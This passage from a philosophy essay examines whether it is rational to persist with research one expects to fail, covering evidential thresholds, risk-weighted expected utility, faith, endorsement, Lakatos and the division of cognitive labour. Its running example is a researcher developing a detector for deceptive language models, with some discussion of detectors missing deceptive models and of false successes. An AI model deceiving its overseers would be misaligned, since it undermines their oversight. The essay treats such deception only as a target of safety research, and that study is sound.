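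Morton and Paul's solution concerns what they call the evidential threshold, which is how strong new evidence must be before a person changes her mind. They think rational people can set this threshold at different levels, because evidence about a distant goal seldom forces a single conclusion. Accuracy rules out some levels first, and a person may then use whichever remaining level best serves her practical aims. Someone committed to a difficult goal has a reason to set her threshold higher than an onlooker would, since a temporary loss of confidence could make her quit. For example, a student who is still choosing a subject may rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has chosen physics, she should need much more than one bad exam to conclude that she cannot do it.

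The usefulness of confidence affects only how much evidence the student needs before she revises her opinion of her chances. She never treats it as a reason to think that she will pass. After the bad exam, she changes how she studies, and she remembers the result, so that if more bad results follow, she will at some point lower her confidence sharply.

Morton and Paul work this out for plain beliefs and leave open how it would apply to credences. One possible extension is for the researcher to keep her estimate at 5% until her combined results are at least four times as likely if the approach is hopeless as if it could work. Each failure is 1.5 times as likely if the approach is hopeless, so three failures are about 3.4 times as likely (1.5³), and she stays at 5% and redesigns her experiments. A fourth failure raises the ratio to about 5.1, so she lowers her estimate to 1% in one step.

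This extension conflicts with Bayes' rule, which requires some change after every informative result. Morton and Paul anticipate this objection and suggest that readers who share it should conclude that people need beliefs as well as credences. That doesn't help safety researchers much, because their employers and regulators often want a number. After three failures, the researcher would say 5% while a colleague with the same data would say 1.5%. By Morton and Paul's own reasoning, only the person who has to keep going has a reason to use the higher threshold, so the researcher should give the colleague's figure to anyone deciding whether to fund the detector or rely on it.

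Their account has other limits:

- It applies only while the evidence is inconclusive. Morton and Paul criticise popular books on grit for implying that optimism is justified whenever it is useful, however deluded it may be.
- Commitment does not change the meaning of evidence a person already has. An adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, and has always failed, cannot make it reasonable to expect a world-class career by resolving to have one.
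- People with few resources may do better with a low threshold. A poor student who refuses to drop a course and then fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, whereas a richer student would recover. A safety team with one year's money is in a similar position to the poor student.

A high threshold also makes people slow to respond to good news. Morton and Paul consider this a minor drawback, because overconfident people tend to skip work that still needs doing. In safety research it may even be an advantage, since a team whose detector catches its first few deceptive models should not relax. The danger is that the team will be just as slow to admit that a detector already in use is missing some deceptive models.

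### How much is up to the researcher

Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, objects that Morton and Paul should explain grit by freedom rather than commitment. He compares a graduate student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler who keeps trying to win the jackpot on a slot machine. Even if their odds are similar and both stay committed despite repeated failure, the student can easily be rational, but the gambler looks deeply irrational. Marušić thinks this is because the student's efforts affect whether she succeeds, while the gambler has no influence once his coin is in the machine.

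Morton and Paul could answer that their account already excludes the gambler, because the odds on a slot machine are fixed and he has no inconclusive evidence to interpret generously. But this answer partly concedes the point, because one reason evidence about a research project is inconclusive is that the researcher can still change how the project goes.

Marušić has two further objections. The first is that if commitment does not change the meaning of old evidence, a person can show grit only in response to evidence she has not yet considered, so the less she thinks before committing herself, the grittier she may be afterwards. This is overstated, since the researcher could not have worked out beforehand how her four experiments would turn out. But she could have decided in advance what four failures would mean, and then it is hard to see why commitment should entitle her to interpret them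 more favourably. The second objection is that a gritty person cannot justify her confidence to others. If a careers adviser asks why she will succeed where so many have failed, she would honestly have to answer that she uses a high threshold because she has committed herself, which is not evidence that she will succeed.

On Marušić's view, a person deciding what to do treats bad results as information about how difficult the task is and looks for a new way of doing it, rather than merely predicting whether she will succeed. She loses her grit when she starts asking what her chances are. In their 2019 paper, Morton and Paul replied to an earlier version of this view, which covered only actions that people are sure to complete if they keep trying. But someone starting a PhD seldom knows whether effort will be enough. Marušić now holds that the more an outcome is up to a person, the more resilient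 she may be.

Before deciding how far to resist a bad result, a safety researcher should find out what caused it. If an experiment failed because someone had mislabelled the training data, she can fix the labels. If a well-run experiment found no difference between the internal activity of honest and deceptive models, she has learned something about the models that determination will not change. A regulator also has to find the cause when a new rule seems to fail, since she can redraft a badly written rule but may have no power over a company determined to evade it.

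### Giving more weight to the best outcome

Some people lose confidence that they will succeed and carry on anyway. In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, Rioux (2022) describes two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, who have each had a manuscript rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules looks for other work, while Gabriel revises his manuscript and sends it out again.

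Rioux thinks that both can be rational. People want an option that might turn out very well, but they also want one that is very likely to turn out fairly well. These aims often conflict, and Gabriel gives priority to the first. His hope directs his attention to how good success would be and away from how improbable it is, so it affects his decision but not his estimate of the odds.

To show that this can be rational, Rioux uses a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Risk-weighted expected utility is a decision rule that lets people give the best outcomes more or less weight than their probabilities alone would give. For an option with two possible outcomes, its value is

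worse + r(p) × (better − worse),

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. It equals 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. People whose r(p) is below p are risk-averse, because a chance of something better counts for less with them than its probability. People whose r(p) is above p are risk-inclined.

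Suppose that a project has a 0.1 chance of producing something worth 100 and otherwise produces nothing, and that the alternative is a sure 15. The decision then depends entirely on r:

| Attitude to risk | Value of the project | Decision | Chance of success at which the project equals the sure 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 10 | Quit | 15% |
| Risk-inclined, r(p) = √p | about 32 | Persist | about 2% |
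| Risk-averse, r(p) = p² | 1 | Quit | about 39% |

With the same payoffs, the researcher at 5% would value her detector at about 22 if she used √p. The value would fall to just over 15 after two failures and about 12 after three. This kind of hope would keep her working through two failures, which she must still take seriously under Bayes' rule, and then she should stop. If she also used the high evidential threshold, she would continue until the fourth failure.

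Morton and Paul doubt that hope can justify perseverance when a person has other good options. They compare such hope to keeping two sets of books, one for what she believes and one for what she acts on. Treating a sound ladder as unsafe can be sensible because a fall would do so much harm, but devoting years to a project one believes will fail is more like climbing a ladder one believes is broken. Their criticism succeeds against Pettit's account of hope. Gabriel, however, has only one estimate of the odds, and he differs from Jules in what he does with it.

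Morton and Paul have a better objection to explaining grit by a taste for risk. Research in economics and psychology suggests that most people are risk-averse in many situations, yet risk-averse people can be gritty. Rioux answers that a person's attitude to risk can differ between parts of her life, so she may be cautious about sports injuries and bold about her career. Buchak assumed that each person has a single attitude to risk, partly because she worried that people otherwise could not compare outcomes in different parts of their lives. Rioux replies that Buchak is unsure whether people can always make such comparisons.

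This flexibility makes it easier to excuse almost any decision to continue, though Rioux does set some limits. She follows Buchak in rejecting the rule of looking only at the best possible outcome, since nearly every option has some tiny chance of a wonderful result. She also thinks that a person's weighting is unreasonable if it ruins the other things that person cares about, and that even hopeful people should often give up when the odds are very poor. But she accepts many weightings within those limits, so her theory can show that persisting is permissible without helping the researcher much in deciding whether to persist.

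A more serious problem arises when someone makes the same choice many times. A funder who backs 100 independent projects like the one in the table can expect about 10 successes, worth 1,000 in total, while the safe alternative would produce 1,500. The chance of getting the 15 or more successes needed to match that is only about 7%. Buchak argues that a person making a single choice doesn't have to care only about how it would turn out on average if repeated, which defends the researcher but not a funder who does repeat the choice.

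### Why free evidence usually helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. This is a well-known argument against avoiding bad results, which a researcher may be tempted to do if she knows they discourage her. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had already reached the same result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had anticipated it in a 1931 paper.

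The proof is short. Someone who decides without running a test has to choose one act for all the results it might have had. Someone who runs the test first can choose the best act for whichever result she gets, and that act is at least as good, given the result, as the one she would have chosen blindly. Since this holds for every result, it also holds on average. In symbols,

Σ p(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ p(e) × EU(a | e),

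where e stands for the possible results, a for the available acts, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of an act given a result. The sums run over results, and each maximum is taken over acts. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the result. If some result would make a different act better, the left side is larger, and a person who maximises expected utility should run the test.

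The theorem assumes that she is such a person, that she updates by Bayes' rule, and that the test costs nothing. It can also fail because running a test can change the payoffs, as Pruss (2026) points out. Starting a car to see whether it works uses up petrol, which makes relying on the car afterwards slightly worse. A crash test that destroys the only prototype is a more drastic case. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise credences under the plausible existing rules for how they should decide. This matters in safety work, where an honest expert may be able to say only that a method has between a 1% and a 20% chance of working.

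### Committing before the evidence arrives

Buchak accepts Good's theorem for people who maximise expected utility, but argues that others can rationally decline free evidence. She uses this to defend a kind of faith. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012), she says that someone has faith in a claim when they take a risk on it and prefer to commit before examining further evidence. Taking a risk on a claim means choosing an act that is better than the alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false. For example, Ann and Erin each think it 90% likely that Dan will keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret at once, while Erin asks someone else about him before telling him hers. Both confide in Dan with the same credence, but only Ann acts on faith.

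Faith in this sense can be rational even for people who maximise expected utility, if waiting has drawbacks. A safety method that arrives after two years of pilot studies may be too late for the AI models it was meant for. Buchak also claims, more surprisingly, that committing early can be rational even when waiting has no drawbacks.

Suppose an engineer is choosing how to spend the next few years. She can build on a new method (act A), which is worth 10 if the method is sound (X) and 0 if it is not, or use an older method (act B), which is worth 5 either way. Her credence in X is 0.9, and she is risk-averse, with the risk function r(p) = p². If she commits to A now, its value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

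She could first run a free pilot test, which has a 20% chance of a bad result. That would lower her credence to 0.65. A would then be worth 0.65² × 10, or about 4.2, so she would switch to B. If she plans to run the test and follow it, she faces three possible outcomes:

- a 77% chance of 10, when the result is good and the method is sound
- a 20% chance of 5, when the result is bad and she switches
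- a 3% chance of 0, when the result is good but the method is unsound

With more than two outcomes, the formula starts with the value of the worst one and adds the improvement from each outcome to the next, multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well. She has a 97% chance of at least 5 and a 77% chance of 10, so the plan is worth 0 + 0.97² × 5 + 0.77² × 5, or about 7.7. It is better for her to commit herself now.

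The test would cut her chance of ending up with nothing from 10% to 3%. It would also cut her chance of the best outcome from 90% to 77%, because the method is sound in 65% of the cases in which the test makes her abandon it. By her own weighting, the second effect outweighs the first. If she maximised expected utility instead, she would stay with A even after a bad result, because A would still be worth 6.5. The test would then neither help nor harm her.

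A stronger test would be worth running. Suppose a bad result had a 10% chance of occurring and would lower her credence to 0.1. Testing first would then be worth about 8.9, compared with 8.1 without testing. Buchak's argument therefore works only within a narrow range, where bad news would be strong enough to change the decision but too weak to show that the change was right. In Buchak's own example, Mary is choosing a business partner while her preferred candidate is under investigation for fraud. Committing at once scores 7.1 and waiting for the report scores 7.05, so even a carefully chosen case gives only a slight advantage to committing early.

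The engineer may receive bad news even if she does not look for it. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, adds that faith includes keeping to the commitment when this happens. The engineer's credence still falls to 0.65, as Bayes' rule requires, but she goes on building. She would now value B more highly, at 5 against 4.2, so she is acting against her current judgement. Buchak replies that the engineer's earlier and later selves disagree and that neither has a better claim to decide. Which self was right depends on whether the evidence was misleading. A person who always follows her latest view may never finish a long project, since her credence will probably dip too low at some point.

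A penalty for backing out can help. If switching to B carried a penalty of more than about 0.8 for the engineer, perhaps because she had promised colleagues she would finish, she would no longer be tempted to switch. Buchak explains wedding and religious vows this way. The penalty cannot make a bad commitment rational, and Buchak holds that people should break even a good one if they find conclusive evidence against it.

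Morton and Paul object that people who avoid evidence about their own performance cannot improve. A runner who never enters a race does not find out what she needs to work on. Buchak can accept much of this, since her theory only forbids looking for evidence in order to decide whether to go on. The engineer may still test her method every week to find its faults. Their other objection is harder to answer. A person starting a long project, they say, cannot foresee its risks or what she will have to give up for it. Buchak's calculation needs a probability for each possible test result before the work begins, and few safety researchers could supply those honestly.

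Howard-Snyder and McKaughan (2022), in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, deny that commitment requires closing one's mind to evidence. They discuss Buchak's case of a man who finds an envelope containing evidence about whether his wife has been unfaithful. Buchak thinks he shows a lack of faith if he opens it to decide what to do. They reply that he could be committed to the marriage and still be willing to let strong evidence change his mind, and that by looking he may find that his faith was justified. They also note that things other than evidence test a commitment. Religious believers go through long periods of boredom and fatigue without having learned anything new. Many people in safety work must go through such periods too, and under none of the formulas in this section would that be a reason to stop.

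### Long shots and well-supported projects

Buchak's and Rioux's arguments use the same formula, but Buchak's applies to a risk-averse engineer who starts with a high credence, and Rioux's to a risk-inclined novelist with a low one. Both arguments fail if the two people swap attitudes to risk. An engineer who used √p would still value A at about 8.1 after the bad result, so she would continue with it and have no reason to avoid the test. A researcher who used p² would value a 5% chance of gaining 100 at 0.25, so she would never have started the project.

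Buchak's argument therefore does not support the speculative research described earlier. It applies better to established safety practices. An inspectorate with decades of evidence for its methods may reasonably decide not to reorganise every time a small study casts doubt on them. Rioux's argument does apply to long shots, but it assumes an attitude to risk that many people do not have and nobody has to adopt. Morton and Paul's argument does not depend on attitudes to risk, but it also requires that bad results leave the question open.

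All three could also help someone rationalise a failing project, since escalation of commitment (investing more because one has already invested so much) can feel like grit, hope or faith. The researcher is safer if, before she sees any data, she chooses her threshold, her weighting and the results that would make her stop.

### When other people bear the risk

A novelist who fails has mostly wasted his own time, but a safety researcher who chooses a long shot also uses money and skill that could have gone into more reliable work. The people who go without that work's protection did not choose the gamble. Suppose the sure 15 in the table is the benefit of ordinary monitoring, and the 100 is the benefit of a detector if it works, which it probably never will. A risk-inclined researcher would prefer the detector, but many of the people she is trying to protect would not.

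The question of whose attitude to risk should count when someone chooses for others is fairly new. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three possible answers: the chooser may use any rational attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people affected. Deferring is attractive when a doctor treats one patient who can say what she wants. It is harder for a regulator whose decision affects millions of people, because the regulator cannot ask them all and they would disagree.

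In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected with distributing benefits and burdens among people. The talk also proposed a framework that covers cases in which nobody knows the other person's attitude. The formula shows the connection if p stands for a share of the population instead of a probability. If half the population gets 10 and the other half gets nothing, the average is 5, but the formula with r(p) = p² gives 2.5, because it gives more weight to the worse off.

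Buchak had earlier defended that extra weight in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. In the veil of ignorance thought experiment, people choose principles for a society without knowing who they will be in it. She holds that they should be risk-averse, and therefore should care more about those who are worse off. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that her method sometimes recommends options that every rational person affected would reject. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

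Even if these critics are right, their arguments do not justify being risk-inclined with other people's safety. A risk-neutral person would also choose the sure 15 over the long shot, which has an expected value of 10. A public funder can still support research with a 10% chance of success, but success would have to be worth at least 150. Rioux suggests that attitudes to risk may vary between parts of life, so the researcher may be bold in choosing her own career and neutral or cautious when she advises a funder or a company.

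Risk aversion gave the engineer a reason to skip a free test, and it can also lead to bad decisions for other people. If a regulator skipped testing for the same reason before adopting a new inspection system, the public would face a 10% chance of a useless system when testing could have reduced it to 3%. A better way for the engineer to avoid overreacting to weak evidence is to decide beforehand that a mildly bad result will not make her switch, and then run the test. This plan also scores 8.1, and it gives everyone else the result, which may reveal a serious fault that nobody had expected.

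When failure would be a catastrophe, there is no longer a case for committing early. Suppose that the new system is worth 10 if it works and −100 if it fails, while the old one is still worth 5. With a credence of 0.9 that the new system works, a risk-averse regulator using r(p) = p² would value it at −100 + 0.81 × 110, or about −11. A good test result would raise her credence to about 0.96 and the value to about 2, which is still less than 5, so she would keep the old system. A risk-neutral regulator would value the new system at −1 before the test and at about 6 after a good result, so she would adopt it only if it passed.

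## Pursuing an approach one thinks will probably fail

The researcher who gives her deception detector a 5% chance of working still has to argue for it. She writes papers defending it, answers critics and teaches the method to students. People usually argue this way for things they believe, but she thinks her detector will probably fail. Some philosophers of science see nothing wrong with this, because they think research needs people who are committed to ideas, and that people can commit to an idea without believing it is true.

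### Commitment without belief

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think its brilliant colours warn predators that it is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use their colours to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but few people are working on the signalling theory, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she does not believe it.

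Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement." An endorser is willing to assert an idea within her field and feels obliged to defend it. She uses it as a premise in further reasoning, plans her research around it, and stays committed to it despite significant contrary evidence. She cannot endorse an idea she knows is false, and she must aim to help inquiry go well.

A person should not believe something she thinks is more likely to be false than true. Fleisher argues that this rule does not apply to endorsement, which is closer to guessing, since a guesser hopes to be right but does not expect to be. The researcher can therefore endorse her detector when she thinks it has a 5% chance of working, and keep endorsing it when four failed experiments have lowered her estimate to 1%. She does not have to lower her estimate slowly, as she would on the account of grit, or commit before the evidence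 arrives, as she would on the account of faith.

Evidence that an idea is true is a reason to endorse it, and so is any reason to think that work on it will be useful even if it is false. One such reason is that the idea can be tested. The field learns something from a good test whatever the result, though being testable is hardly evidence of truth, since most testable ideas are false. Another reason is that the idea suggests new experiments, as the comparison of gas particles to billiard balls did for physicists. A third is that few others are working on it, although that is, if anything, a reason to doubt the idea.

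A researcher's skills and equipment also count as reasons to choose a theory, because they affect how much she can contribute. But Fleisher excludes some things that would help her work, such as a good sandwich shop beside the laboratory. It might help her think better in the afternoons, but no scientific field accepts it as a reason to choose one theory over another.

Fleisher cites psychological experiments in which groups whose members disagreed at first and debated were better at finding the truth. He also cites a dispute over whether small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores belong to a new human species or to modern humans with a growth disorder. According to De Cruz and De Smedt, the dispute made each side look for new evidence, re-examine old assumptions and answer objections it might otherwise have ignored. These benefits depend on having opponents. If everyone on a company's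 safety team endorses the same detector, they will stick to it stubbornly with no one to debate them.

Fleisher also offers a decision theory in which endorsing an idea becomes more valuable to a researcher once she has endorsed it, so her commitment can survive a large fall in the idea's probability. The theory describes committed researchers well, but it is less convincing as a justification because it would also keep someone working on a hopeless project. A researcher still needs a way to tell whether the idea remains worth her time.

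### What makes an idea worth pursuing

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when the evidence justifies treating it as true. They pursue a theory by working on it, which requires only that it be promising. Philosophers call an idea that deserves such work "pursuit-worthy."

In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) list several criteria that philosophers have proposed since then. Laudan's was the rate at which an idea is solving problems. Others have asked whether the idea could produce new empirical results or become part of a coherent whole. Standards of reasoning are usually lower for pursuit than for acceptance, so a loose analogy can be a good reason to look into a theory even though it is a poor reason to accept one.

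In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) uses the discovery that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers to show that pursuing a theory can be rational when the evidence is unfavourable. In 1980 doctors agreed that the cause was excess acid. Treatments based on that theory worked fairly well, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren pursued the bacterial theory anyway and later won a Nobel Prize. The 1954 study had misled people partly because its author used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly.

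Barry Marshall drank a broth of *Helicobacter pylori* to show that the bacteria cause stomach infections. Fleisher argues in *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons* that pursuing an unlikely theory at personal risk is courageous if the expected gain to inquiry is large enough to justify the risk, and reckless if it is not. Cases like Marshall's are memorable because the unlikely theory was right. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had dropped it, and he was wrong. Anyone judging whether unlikely theories are worth pursuing has to count failures like Priestley's as well as successes like Marshall's.

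Duerr and Fischer propose weighing the benefits of pursuing an idea against the drawbacks, as the philosopher Charles Peirce urged. They measure both by qualities such as explanatory power, coherence and simplicity. Knowledgeable judges estimate how much of each quality the idea is likely to have and decide how to trade one against another. The judges must make the same trade-offs they accept in comparable cases, so that their decisions aren't arbitrary.

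A safety funder would also have to count the harm that a method might prevent, which is much harder to estimate than the benefits on this list. A crude filter that blocks requests for help with weapons explains almost nothing, but it may prevent serious harm. Testability favours the deception detector, because researchers can try it out on models they have deliberately made deceptive. But a funder who gave testability too much weight would neglect work on catastrophes that nobody can safely reproduce.

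### Progress and degeneration

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging an idea by how it develops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his method a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science, which was whether evidence could refute a theory. Lakatos instead looked at research programmes, which are series of theories that develop the same basic ideas.

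A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members do not give up, and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they may change when a prediction fails. It is progressing if the changes let it cover new cases or make more precise predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away its failures.

The hard core of the detector programme might be that deceptive models leave a readable trace in their internal activity. Assumptions about where the trace appears and how to measure it belong to the protective belt. Suppose the detector misses a model trained to lie about its sources. The researcher decides that the trace appears later in processing than she had thought, and predicts that a revised detector will also catch a different model, trained to hide its plans. If the revised detector catches that second model, the programme has progressed. If she responds to every miss by saying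 that the model was not being deceptive, the programme is degenerating.

This test can distinguish a researcher who learns from each failure from one who only makes excuses, even if both give their projects a 1% chance of success. But a programme can progress as science without making anyone safer, as when its predictions become steadily more precise but hold only for small laboratory models.

Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, and he did not say when to give up on an old one. Paul Feyerabend therefore called the method "anarchism in disguise", according to PhilPapers' literature guide *Imre Lakatos*. Laudan objected that scientists should be free to change a programme's hard core as well. Feyerabend was right that the test provides no stopping point, but a funder can still use it to compare two programmes, and a researcher can decide beforehand how many revisions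 she will allow herself without a successful new prediction.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

A group may also do better if some of its members work on an approach that everyone considers inferior. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to the same safety problem. However many people work on them, the first has at most a 50% chance of success and the second at most 20%. Each new person closes 30% of the gap between an approach's current chance and its maximum, so with n people the first has a chance of 0.5 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) and the second has a chance of 0.2 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). The two approaches succeed or fail independently.

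If all ten choose the first approach, their chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 49%. If three of them move to the second, the first has a 45.9% chance and the second 13.1%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.459) × (1 − 0.131) ≈ 0.53.

| Researchers on the first approach | Researchers on the second | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 48.6% |
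| 9 | 1 | 51.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 52.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 52.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 51.3% |

The split helps because each person added to the first approach raises its chance of success by less than the person before. The tenth person adds only 0.6 percentage points, while the first person on the second approach raises its chance from zero to 6%. The three researchers on the second approach can therefore think it will probably fail and still be right to work on it. With these figures, a group of four or fewer should all work on the first approach, so the argument applies better to a whole field than to a small team.

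Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, used a formula of the same kind. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. Each chose the method with the better prospects, so nobody tried the other one, which was the only one that could succeed. If the two methods could not both work, as Kitcher assumed for simplicity, the best split in the example would be six and four, with a 59% chance of success.

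Kitcher argued that ambition could lead an individual to volunteer for the worse approach. Suppose that if an approach succeeds, everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of winning a single prize. With ten people on the first approach, each has a 4.9% chance of a prize, while someone alone on the second has a 6% chance. One person would therefore switch, but a second would not, leaving nine on the first approach and one on the second. Selfish researchers would thus get part of the benefit of dividing the work, raising the group's chance of success to 51%.

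Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, because it helps spread researchers efficiently across programmes. He also considers rewarding people for how much they raise a project's chance of success. If ten researchers chose between two programmes one at a time, and each joined the one whose chance of success she would raise most, they would split six and four, which is nearly the best split.

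Safety work is poorly suited to prizes because nobody can show when a catastrophe was prevented. Fleisher's version doesn't rely on prizes, because an endorser counts her contribution to the group's chances of success as a reason to choose a project. Kitcher had dismissed a similar idea, saying that it removed the conflict between individual and group by "redefinition", since it simply declared that a rational person does what is best for the group. Fleisher replies that the idea helps explain how real researchers behave. It also fits safety researchers who care more about preventing harm than about who gets the credit.

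### Keeping an unpopular approach alive

The worked example treats the chances as known and fixed, but researchers revise their estimates as results come in. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews Kevin Zollman's computer simulations of this process. The simulated scientists repeatedly choose between methods, as a gambler chooses between slot machines, and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. Each scientist always uses the method that currently looks best.

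A run of bad luck can make everyone abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. This happens more often in groups where everyone sees everyone else's results, so groups with fewer connections reach the right answer more often, though more slowly. Stubborn members can also protect a group from giving up too early. But if people are stubborn and also see few of each other's results, the group may not agree in a reasonable time. Disagreement helps when it lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

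Rosenstock and colleagues object that restricting communication achieves this benefit by keeping useful data from people, and that it helps mainly with hard problems, where good data are scarce. Wu and O'Connor prefer to leave the task to funders, who could spend most of their money on the most promising approaches and reserve smaller sums for others. Funders could also award some grants by lottery, with better odds for stronger proposals. Under such a system, work on a safety method that will probably fail could continue without anyone having to be irrationally stubborn.

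Wu and O'Connor also warn that an industry can exploit disagreement among scientists. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company could similarly fund several safety methods that are unlikely to work and ask regulators to wait for the results.

### Shared flaws and false successes

Two safety approaches may depend on the same mistaken assumption even if their methods differ. Suppose that both approaches in the example can work only if deceptive models leave a readable trace, that the chance of this is 60%, and that the approaches are otherwise independent. Each approach's own chance of success stays the same, but the two are now more likely to fail together. The split of seven and three then gives a 49.0% chance of success, compared with 48.6% for putting everyone on the first approach. If the second approach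 could work only in cases where the first could work too, the split would give 47%, which is worse than no split. A funder who wants variety should ask what would make both approaches fail.

The models also assume that people will recognise success. Kitcher states that any answer in his example is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". When he turns from methods to theories, he assumes that no false theory will overcome all its problems, which he admits is very optimistic. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) makes the related criticism that Strevens's defence of the reward system relies on strong unstated assumptions about whether other scientists can replicate the findings. Safety researchers are in a worse position than Kitcher's chemists, because a method that prevents a rare disaster can produce the same results for years as one that does nothing.

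Suppose a failed approach has a 10% chance of appearing to succeed. If all ten researchers work on the first approach, the chance of a false success is about 5%. If seven work on the first and three on the second, the chance of at least one false success rises to about 14%. The split adds about four percentage points to the chance of a real solution and nearly nine to the chance of a false one. If a company would release a dangerous model because of a false success, the split could do more harm than good.

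An apparent success is less trustworthy when the approach was less likely to work. It would be real 89% of the time for the first approach, 60% for the less likely second approach, and 34% for a detector that started with a 5% chance of working. A group that pursues several approaches therefore needs independent checks on any that seem to have worked, and the checks should be strictest for those it thought least likely to succeed.

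### Asserting what one does not believe

Ellie says in print that the signalling theory is true but privately says she doubts it. Several philosophers think this is insincere, and Elizabeth Jackson also calls it spineless. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, replies that sincerity means not trying to deceive people. He distinguishes two kinds of assertion in research. When Ellie reports an experiment, she expects readers to take her word for it, so she needs strong grounds for what she reports. When she takes a side on an open question, she expects colleagues to argue back. They know she may be acting as an advocate and don't take her word for it, so she doesn't mislead them.

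Fleisher answers the charge of spinelessness by arguing that people show courage when they defend an idea in public while admitting that the evidence is against it. Someone who believed the idea would have to give it up or ignore the evidence.

The reply to the charge of insincerity depends on the audience. Fleisher concedes that an assertion may reach people it was not meant for, and he thinks researchers should do more to explain how debates within a field differ from statements to outsiders. Few people outside entomology will act on a paper about moths, but company executives, journalists and government officials may read a paper entitled "Detecting deception in language models" within days and take "our method detects deception" as a report of fact. Safety researchers should therefore say in the paper itself how likely they think its claims are to be true, even where the customs of their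 field would let them leave this out.

### Pursuing a method and vouching for it

Fleisher limits endorsement to inquiry. People should still follow their beliefs and credences when they bet, do engineering or advise on public policy. When the researcher designs her next experiment, she may assume that deceptive models leave a trace. But her company may not rely on that assumption in a safety case for releasing a model, because the people the model might harm need to know how likely the assumption is to be true.

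Grant applications are a harder case because they are part of research but also ask someone else to make a decision. Fleisher discusses an atheist scientist who can get a grant only if he believes in God. Fleisher argues that the scientist should not form the belief to get the money, but that it might be rational for him to endorse theism if that would help him learn more. Even if this is right about the scientist's own attitude, it does not entitle him to mislead the funder. A safety researcher can argue in an application that her method deserves study, but she should still say that she expects it to fail.

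An endorser feels obliged to defend her method, which makes her useful in a debate but unsuitable for deciding whether it is ready to use. A company can give that decision to someone who has not endorsed the method and does not report to anyone who has. Otherwise, her advocacy may create false assurance, where people feel safer because of work that has not reduced the danger. If an official who has read her paper asks whether the detector works, her honest answer is that it probably does not.

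## Working without hope of success

Suppose the researcher's estimate of the chance that her detector will work has fallen to 0.1%, and picturing success only reminds her how unlikely it is. She still has hope under the standard account, but she has lost it in the ordinary sense, because the chance no longer encourages her. Several philosophers and writers on AI safety think she can carry on anyway, and some think she would be better off without hope.

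### The Stoics and Camus

*Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65* includes advice from an earlier Stoic, Hecato, that people who stop hoping will also stop fearing. Seneca compares hope and fear to a prisoner and a guard bound by the same chain. Both trouble people who fret about the future and neglect the present.

This advice is compatible with safety work, even though that work consists largely of thinking about the future. Seneca calls foresight the noblest blessing of the human race and objects only to the torment people add to it. An engineer can list the ways a reactor might fail without lying awake worrying about them.

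Some of Seneca's remedies are safe only in private life. In *On Despising Death*, he told his friend Lucilius, who was anxious about a lawsuit, to assume that what he feared would certainly happen and then measure how bad it would be. That may calm a litigant, but an inspector who really thought an accident was certain would have no reason to inspect. In another letter, *On Groundless Fears*, Seneca allows people who cannot master their fear to temper it with hope, and tells them to believe what they prefer when the matter is in doubt, but nobody should write a safety report that way.

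Albert Camus rejected hope for a different reason. In the Greek myth, Sisyphus must push a rock up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. Camus saw human life as absurd in the same way, because people ask what it means and get no answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he opposed hope for an afterlife and hope founded on a great cause, since social utopias tend to become dictatorships. Sisyphus expects nothing better and sees his situation clearly, and Camus concluded that we must imagine him happy. Yet Camus admitted that living without hope is nearly impossible, and in a letter he called one of his later works a "book of hope".

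Sisyphus is a poor model for a safety researcher in one respect. His failure harms nobody else, and he cannot choose another task. A safety researcher is trying to protect people, so she should not be content with a detector that never works if she could do something more useful.

### Duty and upkeep

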